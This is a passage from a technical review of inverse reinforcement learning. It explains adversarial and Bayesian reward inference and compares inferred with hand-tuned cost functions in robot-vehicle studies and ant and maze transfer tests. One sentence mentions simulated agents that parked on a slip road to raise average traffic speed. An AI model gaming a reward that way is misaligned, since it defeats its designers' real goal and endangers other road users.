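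Their method trains a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a given step came from the demonstrations and not from the current policy. A step consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The discriminator has a particular form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp F(s, a, s′) / (exp F(s, a, s′) + π(a|s))

F(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The probability π(a|s) that the policy takes the action is already known, so the training only has to fit r and h, which are both neural networks. It repeats four steps:

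1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Train the discriminator to separate these recordings from the demonstrations.
3. Give each step a reward of log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

Suppose the policy takes some action with probability 0.2 and exp F is 0.6. Then D is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. The action looks more like the demonstrator's behaviour than the policy's, so the policy learns to take it more often. In general, the reward in step 3 is F − log π(a|s), which is F plus a bonus for actions the policy rarely takes. Ideally, training ends with the policy behaving exactly like the demonstrator and D equal to ½ everywhere.

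At that point F equals log π, which is Rawat and Rust's example of a reward that only restates the policy. Fu and colleagues therefore split F into r and the h terms. The h terms have the same form as potential-based shaping, so they can absorb whatever depends on the old environment, and the user keeps only r. The split is guaranteed to recover the true reward only under restrictive conditions, including that the reward depends on the state alone. A closely related method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a discriminator without this structure. Once training succeeds, the discriminator outputs ½ for every input, so it is no use as a reward.

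### A distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), infer a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. They start with a prior P(R), which states how plausible each reward function R was before anyone saw the demonstrations, and apply Bayes' theorem:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × ∏ᵢ exp(α Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) / Zᵢ

Q*(s, a; R) is the expected return under R from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The number α measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities of the available actions add up to 1.

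Ramachandran and Amir sample from this distribution. Their algorithm starts with a random reward function, proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects it depending on how much more or less probable the new reward function is. It recomputes the optimal policy only when the change alters which policy is optimal. They also proved that the policy that is optimal for the distribution's average reward function has the smallest expected loss, so a designer who wants a single policy can train it on that average.

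For grass, the distribution shows how precisely the recordings determine the costs. If only ten drivers passed each site and split 9–1 and 5–5, a rough calculation with a flat prior puts l between about −0.01 and 0.23 with 95% probability, so the path might cost nothing. A thousand drivers per site would narrow this range to between 0.10 and 0.12. With site 1 alone, the distribution stretches along the whole line of solutions in the table. For ice, the distribution is the same as the prior. A designer who thinks ice is dangerous can put that belief into the prior, and the recordings won't change it, but the cost of ice is then hand-engineered.

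Ziebart and colleagues criticise Bayesian IRL for assigning probabilities to single actions instead of whole trips. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the same place, and two of them share their first road. Their maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others, only because of where the roads fork. The difference was small in their study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the maximum entropy model's predicted route overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 77.3% for the action-based model.

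### What people still choose

That taxi study also shows how much manual work goes into an inferred reward. Ziebart and colleagues described each road by its type, speed and number of lanes, and each junction by the kind of turn. This gave 22 features, and the algorithm fitted only their weights. The researchers also discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, and compared each remaining trip only with a limited set of reasonably good routes.

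Neural networks reduce the work on features. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, for Google Maps, fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. But somebody still has to decide what information the model receives. If the map doesn't record which surfaces are grass, no amount of data will reveal how much to penalize crossing grass.

Rawat and Rust note that researchers often fix the discount factor in advance too, although the data can determine it in some circumstances. The choice affects the inferred reward. Suppose drivers accept a slow first street because it leads to a fast one later. An algorithm that assumes they hardly look ahead can explain this only by inferring that they like the slow street. Bayesian methods need further choices. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) takes as given the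 feature function, the discount factor, the prior and a number for how rational the demonstrator is.

Engineers also choose hard constraints by hand. With the inferred costs, the best policy drives over the grass whenever the detour is longer than 30 m. If the grass is a memorial garden, the company may want the vehicle to avoid it however long the detour. No finite cost can guarantee this, so an engineer has to remove crossing the garden from the vehicle's permitted actions.

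Gammelli and colleagues advise designers choosing demonstrations to ask who the expert is and which parts of the expert's behaviour are worth imitating. For behavioural cloning, they describe one filter that keeps only the recordings with the highest return, but this requires a reward function to begin with. In their experiments, Fu and colleagues trained a program on the true reward, used it as the demonstrator, and hid that reward from the IRL algorithm. This is a sensible way to test an algorithm, but it doesn't address how to choose the expert.

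Inferring a reward differs from engineering one only in degree. IRL infers the weights from demonstrations, so designers don't have to set them by hand, which participants in the Hungry Thirsty study found very hard. But it requires assumptions about how demonstrators behave.

### Recent algorithms

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 has aimed to make inference more stable, more efficient or less dependent on large numbers of demonstrations. Instability mainly affects adversarial methods, in which the reward changes while the policy is still learning from it. *SR-Reward* (2025) adds that these methods need extra interaction with the environment, and that no theory shows they do better than inferring the reward first and training the policy afterwards. It therefore learns the reward separately from the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement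 Learning* (2025) keeps the adversarial approach but stores old examples for the discriminator to train on, updates the discriminator several times for each policy update, and caps extreme rewards.

In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) limit how far the reward can move at each update. They prove that each update makes the demonstrations more probable under the model if the policy is computed exactly. Their practical algorithm only approximates this, by adapting its step size. It matched or beat earlier IRL methods on simulated robot tasks and on a model of real animal behaviour, and its training was noticeably steadier.

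*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) avoids the loop. Its method, GenPQR, clones the demonstrator's policy with an ordinary classifier, then uses regression to infer a reward from the action probabilities. Since many rewards fit equally well, the user must supply a rule that picks one, for example that standing still always earns 0. GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than its predecessor, DeepPQR, which needs one reference action with a known reward. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption behind such a rule is wrong, the inferred reward will be wrong even though it fits the behaviour perfectly, and predictions for a changed environment may fail. They also give a case where such an assumption seems reasonable. In a 2026 study of people who read serialised fiction, the researchers assumed that a reader who stops gets nothing further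 from the story.

Bayesian methods have mainly suffered from the cost of computation. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the standard approach has to solve a planning problem for every reward it considers, possibly thousands of times. That method and the newer one by Bajgar and colleagues turn the calculation round. They infer the values Q* directly and obtain the reward from them by subtraction:

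R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

Computing rewards from values takes one step, whereas computing values from rewards requires planning the whole task. Bajgar and colleagues also replaced sampling with a faster approximation, and their method is the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method shown to learn from raw pixels. They tested it on tasks including simulated motorway driving and two Atari games. Because the method estimates how uncertain the inferred reward is, it can also identify the starting point from which another demonstration would be most informative.

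*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the choice of environment. The method first collects demonstrations under each of the available dynamics in turn to get a reliable first estimate of the reward. It then requests demonstrations wherever they would reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In the paper's experiments, it needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that transfers. The delivery company could do the equivalent by noticing after site 1 that the cost of path is still uncertain and sending the next drivers somewhere with a longer detour.

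## Experiments that compare inferred rewards with hand-tuned ones

Most direct comparisons between inferred and hand-tuned rewards come from robot vehicles. These vehicles usually have a planner, a program that repeatedly compares possible paths and picks the one that a cost function scores lowest. The planner and the cost function together act as the policy, so experimenters can swap one cost function for another without changing the rest of the vehicle.

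The inferred cost function does better in most of these comparisons. Many of them, however, measure how closely a policy matches human driving, which IRL cost functions are fitted to reproduce. Fewer studies count collisions, emergency stops or human interventions, and their results are more mixed.

### A golf cart in Milton Keynes

In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) used a converted golf cart that drives on footpaths and cycle lanes. Over a year, 13 people drove it around the English city of Milton Keynes, and the researchers extracted more than 25,000 trajectories of about 15 m each from over 120 km of driving. For each 25 cm cell of ground near the cart, the software recorded the average height of whatever the laser scanners hit, how much that height varied, and whether any scan had reached the cell.

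The researchers were already using a hand-designed cost function on the cart. It treats a cell as an obstacle if the height within it varies a lot or if no laser has reached it, and then enlarges every obstacle by the radius of the smallest circle that would contain the cart. The inferred cost function is a neural network that turns the laser measurements into a cost for each cell. Wulfmeier and colleagues fitted it with maximum entropy IRL to a random 95% of the trajectories and drew their test trajectories from the rest. They tried three network designs. Lower numbers are better in every column:

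| Cost function | Negative log-likelihood | Modified Hausdorff distance | Driven paths wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 78.13 | 0.284 | 44.1% |
| Basic network | 69.35 | 0.221 | 47.1% |
| Network with pooling | 69.73 | 0.230 | 100% |
| Multi-scale network | 65.39 | 0.200 | 20.6% |

Negative log-likelihood measures how well a cost function predicts the paths people drove. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the maximum entropy model gives to each of those paths, averaged over the test set. A 15 m path crosses roughly 60 cells, so the multi-scale network's score corresponds to a probability of about 34% for each move the driver made, compared with about 27% for the manual cost.

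The modified Hausdorff distance compares the shapes of two paths. It is the larger of two averages: the average distance from each point on the first path to the nearest point on the second, and the same average measured from the second path to the first. Two parallel paths of equal length, side by side, 20 cm apart, have a distance of 20 cm. For each test drive, Wulfmeier and colleagues generated ten paths from each cost function and compared them with the human driver's path.

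The last column comes from a different test, in which the researchers invented paths that run into obstacles and set each network's threshold so that it rejected all of them. They then counted how many human-driven paths each network also rejected. The manual cost has no threshold to set, but it too rejected every colliding path.

All three networks predicted the drivers better than the manual cost did, but only the multi-scale network was better at recognising safe paths. The basic network was slightly worse at this than the manual cost. The network with pooling (a step that blurs fine detail) had clearly better likelihood and distance scores than the manual cost, but it rejected every path, so a vehicle using it at that threshold would never move.

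The test was also easier than one might expect from the number of trajectories. Many trajectories overlap, and the researchers chose the test set at random, so a test trajectory may well cover some of the same ground as a training trajectory. All the trajectories come from 13 drivers in one city, so the results don't show how either cost function would perform somewhere new.

### A scanner tilted by one degree

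*Watch This* also includes one of the few tests that deliberately introduce a fault. If one of the laser scanners is tilted up or down by as little as 1° from the angle the software assumes, its measurements no longer line up with those of the other scanner. The mismatch grows with distance, so flat ground ahead appears to vary in height, and the manual cost treats it as a wall.

| | Manual cost | Multi-scale network |
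|---|---|---|
| Driven paths wrongly rejected, correct calibration | 44.1% | 20.6% |
| Driven paths wrongly rejected, tilted scanner | 97.1% | 52.5% |
| Negative log-likelihood, tilted scanner | 89.40 | 69.35 |
| Modified Hausdorff distance, tilted scanner | 0.432 | 0.267 |

With the tilted scanner, the manual cost made the map almost impassable. The network got much worse, but it remained usable because it had learned from data with the same fault. In that data, people kept driving straight through the imaginary walls, so the network learned to treat this pattern of measurements as harmless when it could tell it apart from the pattern of a real wall.

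An inference algorithm can therefore compensate for a constant fault that nobody has noticed. This robustness is useful but narrow, because if the scanner slipped after training, the network would have no demonstrations with the fault in them. An engineer who noticed the tilt could recalibrate the scanner, which would help more than switching to the network, because the manual cost rejected fewer good paths with a correctly calibrated scanner than the network did with a tilted one.

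### Starting from the manual cost

IRL corrects a network's costs only along the drivers' routes and the planner's proposed routes. Elsewhere, the costs depend on how the network generalizes from similar-looking cells. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner therefore trained a network in two stages on the same Milton Keynes data (*Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, 2016). They first trained it to reproduce the manual cost over the whole map, then used IRL to adjust it to fit the drivers' routes.

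| Cost function | Negative log-likelihood | Modified Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 56.4 | 0.286 |
| IRL alone | 47.5 | 0.218 |
| IRL after pretraining on the manual cost | 46.8 | 0.182 |

The likelihood scores are not comparable with those in the earlier study because the trajectories are shorter. Pretraining hardly changed the likelihood, but it accounted for about a third of the total improvement in distance.

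The larger benefit was in telling safe paths from unsafe ones. Precision is the share of accepted paths that are drivable, and recall is the share of drivable paths that are accepted. The manual cost function had the highest precision but low recall. It accepted no paths that led to a collision, but often left the cart with no path to take. IRL alone had better recall and noticeably worse precision. The pretrained network came close to the manual cost function's precision and had much better recall. Whether this makes it the better choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is. On a footpath full of pedestrians, accepting one bad path could easily be worse than rejecting twenty good ones.

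Wulfmeier and colleagues also give examples of the manual rule failing. The rule marks a cell as an obstacle when the range of heights in it exceeds a limit. A gentle slope can exceed the limit, as can an underpass, where the lasers hit both floor and ceiling, but a flight of stairs can stay below it. The pretrained network treated slopes as passable and stairs as obstacles. These scenes were hand-picked, so they don't show how often each cost function made such errors.

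So the best cost function in the study was partly hand-engineered. Robotics research on adversarial imitation has moved in a similar direction. According to *RDA*, later work often uses the imitation reward as a shaping term instead of the whole objective. *RDA* also lists drawbacks of learned rewards, including that they need curated data and are hard to correct when they are wrong. Keeping a hand-written part may make correction easier, since engineers can edit it directly.

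### Fitting weights to human driving

In *Driving with Style* (2019), Rosbach, James and colleagues at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Darmstadt tested IRL against an expert's tuning on ordinary roads. Their planner scores about 4,000 possible manoeuvres at a time using a weighted sum of 12 features, including acceleration, distance from the lane centre and distance from the kerb. An expert in motion planning had tuned the weights for general driving, and IRL then adjusted them to fit recordings of a human driver. On separate test roads, the path the planner selected with the learned weights was on average 22% closer to the human drive on straight segments and 4% closer on curved ones than the path it selected with the expert's weights.

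The algorithm also worked when it started from random weights, which is useful because an engineer doesn't have to supply a good starting point. Its learned weights reduced the distance by 73% on straight segments and 43% on curved ones compared with the random weights, but those reductions mostly reflect how bad random weights are.

Several features of the design made the task easier for IRL. The algorithm fitted separate weights for straight and curved roads, while the expert had produced one set for both, so some of the 22% may come from specialisation. Rosbach and colleagues also switched off detection of other road users and recorded only static scenes. During playback, the software returned the vehicle to the human driver's position after every planning cycle, which stopped small errors from building up as they do in cloned policies. Finally, they scored the comparison with the same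 distance they had used to pick which of the planner's manoeuvres counted as demonstrations.

*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that generates 10 to 30 plans for the next five seconds, predicts how nearby road users would respond to each one, and scores the results on seven features such as speed, jerk, headway and predicted collisions. One experiment compared feature weights fitted by IRL with weights chosen by a human expert and kept everything else the same, so any difference must come from the weights. The IRL weights selected plans significantly closer to what the human drivers had done. A different inference method, which maximises the margin between demonstrated and alternative plans, did almost as well.

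The same study compared the full system with a rule-based driver that follows standard formulas for keeping distance and changing lanes. At the end of the five seconds, the system's average error relative to the human driver's position was 2.78, compared with 7.59 for the rules, but the system's figure uses the best of its three most probable plans, whereas the rules produce only one. The system chose the same lane as the human in 90% of cases, and the rules did in 76%. Huang and colleagues tested the plans only against recordings and acknowledge that they still need to test the planner in a simulation where its choices have consequences.

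### Why these scores favour inference

In their second study, Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that learned costs generally predicted drivers' behavior better than the manual cost because the networks are trained partly to make the demonstrations more probable. The manual cost's designer was instead trying to prevent a cart from having collisions.

A manual cost can score worse on negative log-likelihood even when it leads to the same driving. In the example with two patches of grass, doubling both costs doesn't change the lowest-cost route anywhere, but it raises the negative log-likelihood at site 1 from about 0.33 to 0.45 per trip, because the model then predicts too many detours. IRL fits the scale of the costs automatically, but an engineer has no reason to tune it, because the scale doesn't affect a planner that always takes the lowest-cost route.

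A manual cost function also scores worse wherever it is deliberately better than the drivers. If an engineer forbids the vehicle to cross the grass at site 2, the model assigns zero probability to trips in which drivers crossed it, so the negative log-likelihood is infinite, even if every resident of the town would prefer the rule. The Hausdorff distance has a milder version of this fault, since a path 20 cm closer to a wall than the driver's scores the same as one 20 cm further away.

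Scores for closeness to human driving are still useful. When computed on trajectories outside the training set, they can reveal a cost function that has merely memorised its data. Closeness to human driving is also at least part of the goal if the ride should feel natural to passengers. Rosbach and colleagues aimed for a humanlike driving style and got closer to one. However, a closer match to human driving does not show that a policy is safer or more robust.

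One remedy is to give the engineers the same target as the IRL algorithm. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a user study in which people tuned reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated task of landing on a pad, to match the preferences of an expert who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. One group of six saw a score for how well their current weights agreed with the expert, in addition to each trajectory's total reward. An IRL algorithm gets this kind of feedback at every update, but the hand-tuners in most comparisons have not.

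### Collisions and comfort in Las Vegas

The self-driving company Motional tested an inferred cost function on measures other than similarity to human driving. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes the company's system, DriveIRL, which generates 50 to 150 candidate paths, discards those that fail a hand-written safety check, and scores the rest with a neural network. The team fitted the network with maximum entropy IRL on about 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas. They removed scenes with lane changes, so the task was mainly to follow a lane at a sensible speed and distance.

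Their main baseline was the Intelligent Driver Model, a well-known formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car in front and the difference in speed between the two. The formula is hand-engineered, but it is a rule for choosing actions and involves no reward function. On 3,000 test scenes, the results were as follows (for comfort and progress, higher is better):

| | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort | Progress | Distance from human path |
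|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred score with safety check | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.815 | 0.971 | 2.20 |
| Inferred score alone | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.830 | 0.986 | 2.35 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.898 | 0.987 | 4.48 |

The inferred score came about twice as close to the human path, but its other advantages are much smaller. If the collision rate is the share of scenes with a collision, 0.3% and 0.5% correspond to about 9 and 15 scenes, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The formula gave a more comfortable ride and made just as much progress. Adding the hand-written check produced the lowest collision rate, but the formula was tested without that check. The other cars in this test repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react, so some of the collisions might not have happened on a real road.

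Another of the study's experiments suggests that the choice of features matters more than whether the weights are learned or set by hand. In a test on 1,000 scenes, removing one of the network's hand-designed inputs, the predicted time until a collision, raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 5.5%, about eleven times the rate of the simple formula. The choice of demonstrations also mattered. For training, the researchers replaced each human drive with the most similar candidate path, and when they stopped excluding potentially unsafe candidates, the collision rate rose to 3.6%.

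DriveIRL then drove on the Las Vegas Strip with a safety driver. Without the safety check, it drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles. The safety driver took over where the rules required it, such as in construction zones, and twice because of undesired behaviour. With the check, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and all the takeovers were required by the rules. Phan-Minh and colleagues don't report testing a hand-tuned planner on the route, so the takeovers can't be used to determine which kind of cost function handles traffic better.

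Baidu's tests of its Apollo driving platform have a similar gap. In *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018) wanted to replace hand tuning because each new set of weights had to be tested on thousands of driving scenarios. They inferred a reward from more than 1,000 hours of expert driving by comparing each human trajectory with random alternatives in the same situation. In over 3,400 simulated cases of about two minutes each, the resulting planner had no collisions, and its forward acceleration stayed within the limit 99.3% of the time.

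These are good independent measures, but the inferred reward was compared only with another learned reward, from a method that ignored differences between situations. That reward also led to no collisions, and it kept acceleration within the limit 86.8% of the time. Baidu drove more than 25,000 miles on roads with the inferred reward and reports good performance. Fan and colleagues give no results for the hand-tuned reward that theirs was meant to replace.

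### Crusher and its three years of hand tuning

The oldest and most informative comparison used Crusher, an off-road vehicle that could cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. A team at Carnegie Mellon University had to decide how much bush it should drive through to avoid a small ditch. In *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) inferred costs for both overhead images of a whole site and measurements from the vehicle's own cameras and lasers. Their algorithm looks for costs that give an expert's route a lower total cost than the alternatives the planner finds.

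For the overhead images, hand-engineering a map of a 2 km² site took 40 minutes to sort terrain into types and 20 minutes to choose a cost for each type. For the inferred map, an expert spent 12 minutes drawing example routes. The planner's routes were then scored on how far they differed from other expert routes, with 0 being a perfect match. The engineered map scored 0.56 and the inferred one 0.43.

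When the algorithm had only the same five terrain types, it scored 0.52. Better weights therefore account for 0.04 of the improvement, and the remaining 0.09 came from details in the images that the terrain types leave out. In other comparisons, such as the one in Milton Keynes, the inferred cost function also differs from the manual one in how it uses its inputs, so part of the apparent advantage of demonstrations may come from richer inputs.

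Crusher also drove two courses of about 6 km, once with each type of map. Silver and colleagues scored each drive by adding up the cost of the terrain crossed, using the onboard cost function that engineers had written by hand. This function had not been fitted to the demonstrations, so it did not automatically favour the inferred map. The total was 23% lower with the inferred map on one course and 15% lower on the other, even though the vehicle travelled slightly further. Two courses are a small sample, but the improvement in average cost was statistically significant when they treated each stretch between waypoints as a separate trial.

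The onboard cost function was harder to beat. Engineers had worked on it for more than three years. The version-control logs record 145 changes to its structure and more than 300 changes to its parameters, and Silver and colleagues estimate that the work took hundreds of hours. The demonstrations for its replacement covered about 3 km and took a few hours to collect. The team then ran 295 drives between waypoints with each of four cost functions, over 150 km in all, and recorded every emergency stop for safety reasons:

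| Onboard cost function | Safety stops per 100 drives | Commanded speed (m/s) | Motor current (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered | 2.7 | 3.24 | 7.53 |
| Inferred, using the long-range planner | 5.4* | 3.34* | 7.11* |
| Inferred, using the local planner | 3.4 | 3.28 | 7.35 |
| Inferred, using the local planner and adjusted demonstrations | 3.0 | 3.39* | 7.02* |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the hand-engineered version.)

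One of the inferred cost functions was clearly less safe than the hand-engineered one, with twice as many emergency stops. Crusher's long-range planner finds a route without considering how sharply the vehicle can turn, and its local planner then chooses the next short manoeuvre. The algorithm inferred costs that would make the long-range planner imitate the expert, but they were too low to make the local planner steer round obstacles, so Crusher drove too aggressively. An inferred cost function is only right for the planner it was inferred for, much as the participants in the Hungry Thirsty study had fitted their rewards to one learning algorithm.

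Fitting the costs to the local planner brought the number of stops back down. The best version also replaced each demonstrated path with the closest manoeuvre that the local planner could perform. It drove about 5% faster than the hand-engineered version and used 7% less motor current, with no significant difference in safety. However, it had only about nine emergency stops and the hand-engineered version about eight, and with so few events even a fairly large difference could go unnoticed.

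The study is therefore stronger evidence that IRL saves work than that it makes a vehicle safer. A few hours of demonstrations roughly matched years of tuning, though these figures leave out the time spent developing the algorithm and designing the features, which both approaches needed. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (2012), a later study by Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, reported that learning from demonstration outperformed hand tuning in simulation and on a real vehicle, again with less expert time.

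A learned cost can beat a simple hand-written one without demonstrations. In *How Does It Feel?* (2022), an off-road vehicle learned the cost of terrain through self-supervision, using data from its own interactions with the ground. It needed fewer human interventions than the hand-written baseline on all three large courses. The baseline classed most terrain as passable because nothing on it rose above 1.5 m, so it did little to steer the vehicle away from rough ground or low vegetation. Almost any method that accounted for these would probably have done better.

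### What the experiments put under strain

The experiment with the tilted scanner tested robustness to faulty inputs. Crusher's trials over varied natural terrain came closest to testing unfamiliar situations, although the demonstrations also came from several locations and weather conditions. Most of the road studies used new recordings of fairly ordinary driving. None of these experiments changed a vehicle's dynamics and then had it replan with the old cost function.

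These experiments also involved little optimisation. Huang and colleagues' planner chose from at most about 30 plans, DriveIRL from up to 150 paths, and Rosbach and colleagues' planner from about 4,000 manoeuvres. People had designed the generators of these options to produce sensible driving, and DriveIRL also had a separate check to remove dangerous paths. Under these conditions, an error in the cost function can do only limited damage. By contrast, the agents that parked on the slip road to raise the average speed of traffic could try anything the simulator allowed.

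The time spent on the manual baselines ranges from 20 minutes to three years. Inferred rewards most clearly outperformed rough or general-purpose baselines, while the cost function with the longest record of tuning remained competitive on safety. One vehicle is too little evidence to establish a pattern, but a claim that an inferred reward "outperforms manual tuning" is hard to interpret without knowing how much tuning was done.

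| Study | Hand-engineered baseline | Measure independent of the demonstrations | Main result for the inferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wulfmeier and colleagues, *Watch This* | Cost in use on the cart | Rejection of invented collisions | Better with one network of three; coped with a constant sensor fault |
| Wulfmeier and colleagues, pretraining study | The manual cost for the same cart | Rejection of invented collisions | Better recall, slightly lower precision |
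| Rosbach and colleagues | One expert's weights for all roads | None | 22% and 4% closer to the human drive |
| Huang and colleagues | One expert's weights | None | Closer to human plans |
| Phan-Minh and colleagues | Car-following formula | Collisions, comfort | Slightly fewer collisions, less comfort |
| Fan and colleagues | None | Collisions, smoothness | No comparison with hand tuning |
| Silver and colleagues, overhead maps | Terrain types with hand-set costs | Terrain cost according to a hand-written function | 23% and 15% lower |
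| Silver and colleagues, onboard sensors | Over three years of tuning | Emergency stops | Best version about equal; one version had twice as many |

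## Whether an inferred reward still works when the dynamics change

Ng and Russell's argument is about transfer to new dynamics, which the driving studies didn't test. Researchers have tested it in simulation, most often with a four-legged robot that loses the use of two legs. They have also proved theorems about when an inferred reward still works after such a change. It can, but demonstrations from a single environment don't guarantee this unless the designer also assumes something about the form of the reward.

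### Two rewards for the same junction

An agent at a junction can go left to a goal worth 1 or right to a dead end worth 0. The demonstrator goes left. One reward function that explains this choice gives 1 for being at the goal and 0 for being anywhere else. Another gives 0 for choosing left and −1 for choosing right. These last two numbers are the actions' advantages, meaning each action's return minus the best available action's return.

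Now suppose someone swaps what the actions do, so that left leads to the dead end and right to the goal:

| Reward function | Best action before the swap | Best action after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for being at the goal | Left | Right |
| 0 for choosing left, −1 for choosing right | Left | Left |

Both rewards fit the demonstrations, and more demonstrations at the original junction would not distinguish them. A reward is partially identifiable when even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a set of candidates.

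An algorithm can easily end up with the advantages, as adversarial IRL does without the h terms that Fu and colleagues added.

Some differences between rewards, such as an added constant, are harmless in every environment. Others matter only once the environment changes. For example, if no driver encountered ice, the inferred penalty for ice is arbitrary, which matters only when the roads become icy.

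The advantage reward is the goal reward plus a potential-based shaping term, which is the value of the place the agent moves to minus the value of the place it leaves. This comes to 1 − 1 = 0 for left and 0 − 1 = −1 for right. Such a term can't change the optimal policy under any dynamics, as long as the agent computes it from the place it actually reaches. But the advantage reward stores a fixed result for each action, so after the swap, the entry for left still includes the value of the goal, although left no longer leads there.

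### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues call an inferred reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in some set. They proved that an inferred reward is disentangled for all dynamics under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The inferred reward depends only on the state.
- In the training environment, both rewards have the same optimal policy.
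- All states in the training environment are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

The inferred reward then equals the true one plus a constant.

A robot that has to move between rooms A and B at every step illustrates why the states must be linked. It spends equal time in each room under any policy, so, ignoring discounting, an algorithm could add 5 to the reward in A and subtract 5 in B without changing how any two policies compare. If the robot can later stay where it is, the mistaken reward may keep it in A. Letting it stand still during the demonstrations would have linked the rooms and exposed the error.

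Fu and colleagues also state that, conversely, a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This seems slightly too strong, because a goal reward plus shaping computed from the states the agent actually visits also works under all dynamics. Their practical advice to learn a state-only reward still stands, because nothing makes an algorithm keep the shaping separate if it is free to attach rewards to actions.

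The requirement that the true reward depend only on the state excludes many goals. If residents dislike hard braking, the delivery vehicle's true reward depends on an action, and a state-only reward can't represent it. Engineers can sometimes solve this by adding a quantity such as deceleration to the state. The restriction can also lower performance when the dynamics stay the same. In one such test, on a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, the state-only version of the method scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version that could reward actions.

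### A moved wall and a damaged ant

Fu and colleagues first tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) on random environments with 16 states and four actions. The true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. The version of AIRL whose learned reward depended only on the state recovered this reward, and a policy trained on it under new random dynamics was optimal. The version whose reward could also depend on the action recovered a shaped advantage function instead, and its policy did only slightly better than acting at random.

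"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a test in a maze where a wall forced the agent to go around on the left during the demonstrations and on the right afterwards. Agents consistently reached the goal only when AIRL, the paper's method, had learned a reward that depended on state alone. Agents trained on rewards that could also depend on actions took the old route, which the wall now blocked.

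The best-known test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. The researchers shrank and disabled two of its legs. According to Arnob's *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the disabled joints were about 150 times harder to move. The healthy ant ran sideways, but the damaged one had to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs.

| Policy for the disabled ant | Score |
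|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Trained on a state-only reward from an earlier adversarial method | −43.4 |
| Copied from the healthy ant by imitation (GAIL) | −58.8 |

The policy trained on AIRL's inferred reward clearly beat the copied policy, which failed to move forwards at all. Some of the difference is because the copied policy never trained with the damaged legs. A policy that did train with them, using the reward from the earlier adversarial method, also failed, but that method had already done badly on most tasks where nothing changed.

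*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a cleaner comparison because it reran AIRL with two forms of reward. The version whose reward depended only on the state scored 175.5 on the ant and −8.1 in the maze, while the version that could also reward actions scored 46.1 and −19.3. Both had the same chance to practise, so the difference came from the form of the reward. The copied policy in the original maze experiment scored −29.9.

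On the disabled ant, the policy trained on the inferred reward scored about 41% as much as the one trained on the true reward. The true reward was a hand-engineered formula for running forwards, and it transferred to the disabled ant without any inference. The experimenters also scored every policy by that formula, which gave the true reward an advantage that real hand-engineered rewards lack. The 41% therefore shows how much inference can lose when a correct reward is already available, but the comparison didn't include a flawed reward written by hand.

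Policies can score higher than 315.5 on the disabled ant. Arnob trained policies on the true reward with a newer algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), and they averaged 1,089. The inferred reward's score of 130.3 is 12% of that, although SAC might have raised the inferred reward's score too.

### Attempts to repeat and improve on AIRL

In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce AIRL's published score on the disabled ant, so they reported the original 130.3 instead. Their own method, f-IRL, adjusts a state-only reward until the policy visits each state about as often as the demonstrator does. It scored 141.1, and their version of maximum entropy IRL scored 145.5. The appendix also lists 232.5 for f-IRL, but that is the best single run with up to 50 demonstrations.

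These scores are hard to compare with the original ones. Ni and colleagues trained their new policies with SAC but compared them with the earlier true-reward score of 315.5, which came from a different training algorithm. Their table also lists −29.9 as the copied policy's score on the ant, but that is its score in the maze.

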